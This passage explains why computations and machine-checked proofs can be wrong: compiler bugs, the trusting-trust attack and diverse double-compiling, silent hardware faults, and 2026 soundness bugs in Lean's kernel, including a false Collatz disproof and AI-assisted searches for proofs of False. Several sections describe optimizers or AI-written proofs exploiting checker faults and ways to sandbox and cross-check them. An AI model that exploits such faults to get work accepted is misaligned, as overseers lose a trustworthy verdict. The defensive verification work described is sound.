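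Compiler bugs found with random programs may matter little to ordinary programs. The 2019 impact study compiled about 300 Debian Linux packages using compilers with and without known miscompilation bugs. Almost half of the bugs found by random testing changed the compiled code of at least one package, but the packages' own tests failed only twice as a result. Those tests could have missed some errors.

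Compilers for machine-learning code are younger and less dependable. PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, has a compiler that speeds up a model's calculations. For *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 296 high-priority bug reports about PyTorch from one year. In 57 of them (19%), the compiler had produced wrong outputs without raising an error. Only slightly more reports described compiler crashes. One of the wrong-output bugs prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

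The researchers then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The most common type, about a fifth of them, involved data that a program changes in place. A program can have two names for the same block of memory, so a change made under one name should be visible under the other. If the compiler doesn't account for this, the program may keep using the old values. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model to rewrite existing tests to include bug-prone patterns, found 23 new bugs.

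### Compilers that someone has altered

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a deliberate version of the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Somebody could alter a compiler's machine code so that it adds hidden behaviour to certain programs and copies the alteration into every new version of the compiler. The source code of the compiler and the affected programs would show no sign of this. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, cannot show whether the tools that compile it are trustworthy.

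David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler of separate origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's machine code.

The program from the first step and the suspect compiler contain different instructions because different tools made them. But both should come from the same source code, so they should produce the same output from any program they compile, including that source code. If the files in the third step match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler contains the same hidden alteration. The method works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

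Wheeler's method makes reading the source code worthwhile again. Someone still has to read it, because an ordinary bug in the source would appear in both files and they would match.

### Where to look first

Google's figures imply about a 1 in 73 million chance of a silent hardware error when a script runs for one minute on a randomly chosen chip. In CausalVerify, 15.5% of programs ran but were wrong, a rate roughly 11 million times higher.

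The hardware estimate could be far too low without changing the conclusion. If one chip in a thousand is defective and every run on it goes wrong, the error rate is 0.1%. Better models than those in CausalVerify make fewer mistakes, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.9% share of wrong optima in EfficientOpt is 19 times that rate. Nobody has a comparable rate for compilers, since a count of known bugs doesn't show how often ordinary programs trigger them. The Debian results suggest that ordinary programs rarely trigger compiler bugs, at least with a mature compiler.

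An overseer's time is therefore much better spent checking the question, the formula and the data than checking the processor. Testing chips is a job for data-centre operators, who can do it once for all their users. If a result is important enough to calculate twice, it makes sense to have somebody write the program again independently and run it on another machine, which tests both the program and the hardware.

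The same figures mean that when two results disagree, a mistake in the program is by far the more likely explanation, though not always the right one. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spent weeks looking for software bugs when the cause was a defective GPU. In one case, they restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss, a measure of the model's errors, rose sharply in some runs but not others, and at different points each time. A software bug would usually have caused the rise at the same point.

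A low average error rate across many chips is also of little use to someone with a defective one. Anyone who computed 1.1⁵³ on core 59 would have got the wrong answer every time.

### When rare faults matter

Rare hardware faults become routine in very large computations. At one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. AI companies have reported similar rates. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

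Most such errors cause no visible failure; only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance did. Ma and colleagues trained the same models on healthy and faulty machines. The loss stayed similar during initial training even as the models' internal numbers drifted apart, but during later fine-tuning, errors on some machines ruined the model. Training can tolerate a good deal of noise, but a long exact search is more fragile because one wrong comparison can discard the only solution.

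Running everything twice would double the cost, but some calculations have cheaper checks. Lei and colleagues use one for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training. For example:

```
    A         B          AB
  1  2      5  6      19  22
  3  4      7  8      43  50
```

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those sums gives the same totals, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would have added up to 42 and exposed the error. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes a million. Rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on good hardware, so ByteDance's system repeats any suspicious calculation before it reports a fault. The monitoring slowed training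 by 0.86%.

Low fault rates are also misleading when somebody optimizes programs against a fixed checker, because the rates describe programs that nobody selected for triggering faults. Suppose one candidate program in a million passes a check only because of a bug in the compiler or the checker. Among three million independent candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 95%. If correct programs are even rarer, the program that the optimizer keeps probably exploits the bug.

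An AI agent can look up known faults instead of searching for new ones, because public bug trackers list code that triggers them. The best defence is to test the winning program with a compiler, a machine and a checker that the optimizer never had access to, since a program that depends on a bug in one tool will usually fail with another. This is harder to arrange for formal proofs, because people often rely on a single proof checker such as Lean, whose runtime has also had a fault.

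## Faults in the software that runs and checks Lean programs

Lean is a programming language and a proof checker. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), has worked on it since 2023, according to Lean FRO's *About*. Mathematicians use Lean to check theorems, and programmers use it to write software and prove that the software meets a specification. A fault in Lean can make a compiled program misbehave even though the proof about it is sound, or make the checker accept a false theorem. People found faults of both kinds in 2026.

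A theorem in Lean looks much like a line of code:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same result. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a theorem from Lean's library. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore similar to what a compiler does when it rejects text where a program needs a number, except that Lean's types can express mathematics.

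### Why the kernel is small

Most people write Lean proofs using tactics, which are commands that build parts of a proof automatically, and cite theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Tactics can have bugs, and a language model that writes a proof can make mistakes. But every finished proof goes to the kernel, which checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) notes that the rest of the system doesn't need to be trusted, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

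The idea of making a theorem prover's correctness depend on only a small amount of code goes back decades. According to lecture slides from the ITP School (2023), this design makes the prover far more reliable.

Lean's kernel checks the proofs that tactics produce, so a bug in a tactic normally leads to a rejected proof, which somebody notices. An ordinary Python script has no such check, and a bug in NumPy's standard deviation function would give the user a wrong number. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean. To accept the proof, a reader has to trust the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, the kernel, and the layers beneath the kernel, down to the processor, but not the rest of those 13 million lines. A Python script depends on those lower layers too, so Lean's trusted base is much smaller only in the layers above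 them.

The kernel checks a proof about a Lean program's text, but running the program also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting code that the compiled program calls to reserve memory and read files. The proof doesn't establish that the compiler and runtime follow the text. Developers can sometimes choose which software to rely on. Lean FRO (2026) describes a privacy library at Amazon whose developers wrote their own tool for turning Lean into executable code, so they have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

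### A proved program and its runtime

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original data. In a later version, the caller sets the size limit.

This round-trip theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same. The test suite that lean-zip passed and further proofs about its compression method rule that out. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't establish what happens when somebody opens a damaged or malicious file from elsewhere.

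*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes how a programmer tested a verified program in April 2026. The programmer gave the code to a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it fail. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the software 105,823,818 times, while other tools checked for misuse of memory. Claude also wrote 48 input files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

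The tests found no memory fault in the verified code. They did find two faults elsewhere.

One fault was in Lean's runtime, which miscalculated how much memory to reserve for extremely large requests. Its 64-bit sum wrapped around to a small number, just as an 8-bit adder gives 18 for 250 + 24. A small archive that falsely listed a file as impossibly large triggered the fault, causing the runtime to reserve a tiny block of memory and then try to read far more data into it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was already under review when the post appeared.

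This fault is in the trusted computing base. Even if all the proofs about lean-zip are correct, the compiled program could still overwrite memory, because the proofs assume that the runtime reserves as much memory as the program requests.

The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the list of files in a ZIP archive. The parser took a file's size from the archive and requested that much memory without checking whether the archive was large enough to contain the file. An attacker could therefore crash the program (a denial of service) with a 156-byte archive. The `unzip` command checks the size first.

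The agents had proved nothing about the parser, and the problem arose because nobody had specified that it must reject impossible sizes. Testers of CompCert also found bugs only in the parts its proof did not cover. The parser's crash produced an error message, so an overseer would not have mistaken it for a clean run.

The tools found no memory faults in 105.8 million executions, which is impressive but isn't direct evidence for the round-trip theorem. Lean's type system probably explains much of this result, since Claude credited it with preventing whole classes of memory bugs. The tools mostly checked for crashes and misuse of memory, and might have missed a file that decompressed to the wrong text. The theorem rules out that error for files that lean-zip itself compressed.

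### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted the proof, although it was invalid. The proof exploited a fault in the kernel, which failed to check certain arguments in one complicated kind of type definition.

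Kiran Gopinathan reported the fault on July 28, after reducing the "disproof" to a short proof of `False`, which should be impossible to prove in Lean. Logicians call such a fault a soundness bug. A single one makes a checker useless against someone who knows about it, because a contradiction can be used to prove any statement. If 0 equalled 1, for example, doubling both sides and adding 5 would show that 5 equals 7.

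The developers had a fix within an hour of the report and released a corrected version, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean FRO, 2026), the same day. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, classes the fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in the logic that Lean implements. Ordinary source code couldn't trigger the fault, because Lean's front end checks the arguments that the kernel missed. Someone had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

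The proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, an independent program that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's fault, but a week-old version had an unrelated one, which the latest version had already fixed. The "disproof" contained an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept, in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

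A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for this kind of definition was translated from the kernel's. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes the checker as written in Lean itself, which makes it possible to prove things about it. The proof of its correctness did not yet cover the code for these definitions, and de Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the fault.

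### Do independent checkers help?

Lean stores each proof as an object that other programs can check. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) uses the Collatz case to argue that these proof objects are overrated. He compares storing them to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when your car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Storing proofs takes a lot of memory, and he suspects that the systems that do it also tend to put too much into the kernel.

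An alternative to storing proofs dates from the 1970s, when Robin Milner designed a programming language for it. In that language, only a protected part of a program, the kernel, can create a theorem, by applying the rules of logic. Other code has to go through the kernel to create a theorem, so the proof doesn't need to be stored. This keeps the kernel small, but a second program has no proof to check later.

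De Moura, however, concluded from the same case that a second checker makes an attack harder, as long as people keep it up to date. The false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs, and the current version of nanoda rejected it.

In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. The table lists these with the two faults from July.

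| Fixed in 2026 | What was wrong | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | The kernel didn't check part of one kind of definition | The fault could be exploited only from inside the kernel's own process |
| July 28 | The kernel didn't check some arguments (the Collatz case) | Current nanoda rejected the proof; week-old nanoda accepted it, and lean4lean had the same fault |
| August 21 | The kernel's answer to one question could depend on earlier questions | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
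| August 21 | A test for whether something is a proposition could give the wrong answer | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably didn't have the fault |
| August 21 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected |

Nanoda would have protected against two of the three August faults, which shows that a second checker can reject false proofs that the first accepts. Deliberate searches found these faults, so they don't quite supply the example that Paulson was missing, in which a checker catches a false proof that people had believed. The proposition test also shows that independence has limits, because two teams working in different programming languages wrote checkers with the same weakness.

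The overflowing counter can cause both kinds of harm. Lean's official kernel uses the same runtime as compiled Lean programs, so a memory fault in that runtime can also affect the checker. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the attack worked on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. The same release moved to a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could, in rare cases, make Lean produce wrong results. The portable Linux versions of Lean had been using one of those older GMP versions.

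Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. In March 2026, an AI-assisted search found seven in Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq, and Paulson mentions others in Isabelle. AI models have become good at finding vulnerabilities in many kinds of software, and a proof checker is an attractive target because one bug can allow a "proof" of any statement.

### What Lean's developers changed

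Lean's developers fixed the reported problems and looked for related ones. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August 10, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and several extra checks. The kernel now also checks the rules it generates itself, which it used to install unchecked. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) limits each number the kernel computes to 128 MB by default, so that a short proof can't make it compute a number that fills gigabytes of memory.

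In October, Lean began to include four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A single command checks a project with all of them. They include nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory contains a contradiction.

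This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but the official kernel checked the consistency proof, and con-leche still runs on Lean's compiler and runtime. The fourth kernel, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler or runtime bug would have to exist in both languages to cause the same error in both kernels, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

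The extra protection takes little compute. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

These faults don't put the year's machine-checked theorems in doubt. Lean's developers fixed them, and the three from August required deliberately constructed input. Old proofs can also be rechecked with the repaired kernels, and any that depended on one of the known faults would now fail. This is an advantage over the output of an ordinary program, since rerunning the program in a corrected environment tests only that one calculation.

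### Keeping the verdict away from the program

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean checks the file, such as tactics, which users can write themselves. A file from a stranger can therefore run code in the same process as the kernel, and that code could change the kernel's records or what the user sees. The bug fixed on July 22, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, could be exploited only by code running this way. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the bug gave attackers no new power, because such code already had easier ways to cheat.

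The verdict on a Lean proof has to come from a process that the checked program can't influence, and that process should receive only the proof. *AXLE* (2026), a paper about an online service for checking Lean proofs, describes a tool without this protection. The tool assumes that every theorem in a submission has passed through the kernel, so it accepts a false theorem that was added by bypassing the kernel. A checker that starts from a clean state and sends everything through the kernel again will reject that theorem. The tool is meant for cooperative users, and the paper advises anyone with untrusted proofs to add a stricter check.

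Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out four levels of checking, and each also catches what the levels above it catch.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps in earlier theorems and any extra assumptions |
| Replaying stored proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that somebody added without a check |
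| Comparator, with several kernels | Catches deliberate attacks, altered statements, and bugs that only some of the kernels have |

Lean's manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Even a model that intends no harm can produce a proof that exploits a fault in the checker, because a system that rewards every proof the checker accepts also rewards the invalid ones it accepts by mistake.

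A comparator user first writes a challenge file that states the theorem without a proof. The solver submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. As Lean FRO's *Comparator* describes, the tool builds the solution in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the solver's code can reach. It then exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements and everything they refer to, checks the axioms, and sends the proof through the kernels.

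The order of these steps matters because a solution already compiled on the same computer without a sandbox could have altered the challenge file. Comparator would then check the wrong theorem. The method also assumes that the sandbox, operating system and hardware work correctly, and that no bug affects all the kernels at once.

The first two levels would have been enough to expose the joke in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which the security company Trail of Bits published in September. It shows a very short "proof" with Lean's blue check marks next to it. The fault lay outside the kernel. Lean lets a proof hand a calculation to compiled code and take the answer as an axiom, which is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. For one function that cuts out part of a text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers on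 an extreme input, and together those answers made a contradiction.

Such a proof, like an ordinary script, relies on a clean run, so the compiler becomes part of the trusted base. The list of axioms showed the extra assumption, and comparator would reject the proof unless whoever set the challenge had permitted that axiom. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch within five days.

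### Whether it is the right theorem

Even a perfect checker shows only that the formal statement has a proof, so a person has to judge whether that statement is the intended theorem.

Suppose a task asks for a natural number n such that n − 10 = 0. The obvious answer is 10, but Lean would also accept 3. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, and 3 − 10 is 0. The proof for 3 is valid, and every kernel will accept it. If the task was meant to use ordinary subtraction, it should have been stated with integers.

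In a more elaborate example from comparator's documentation, a challenge asks the solver to supply a statement X and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X does. The challenge is meant to settle whether the hypothesis is true, so X should be "true" or "false". But a solver could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as X, which would make the proof trivial. The documentation therefore says that someone or something else must always review solutions to challenges that leave a definition open.

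This matters more now that AI systems write both the mathematics and its formal version. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, argues that the code is important evidence but that readers need to test AI-generated code before relying on it. According to the post, in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically.

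Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, also distinguish checking a theorem from checking the written argument for it. When an AI system translates a proof into Lean, it may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. The Lean proof therefore doesn't establish whether the paper's reasoning is right. The mismatch is not in itself a reason to doubt the theorem, because any valid proof of the correct statement is enough. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists a Navier–Stokes result among the theorems that mathematicians can now count as formalized.

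Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The result concerns the worst case, and mathematicians resolve ordinary ambiguities all the time, but it means no tool can completely replace human judgment.

That judgment is harder for some theorems than for others. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone who can read a little Lean can compare that sentence with the formal version in a few minutes, even though the proof runs to millions of lines. A theorem about fluids depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and what counts as a solution, which a reader also has to check.
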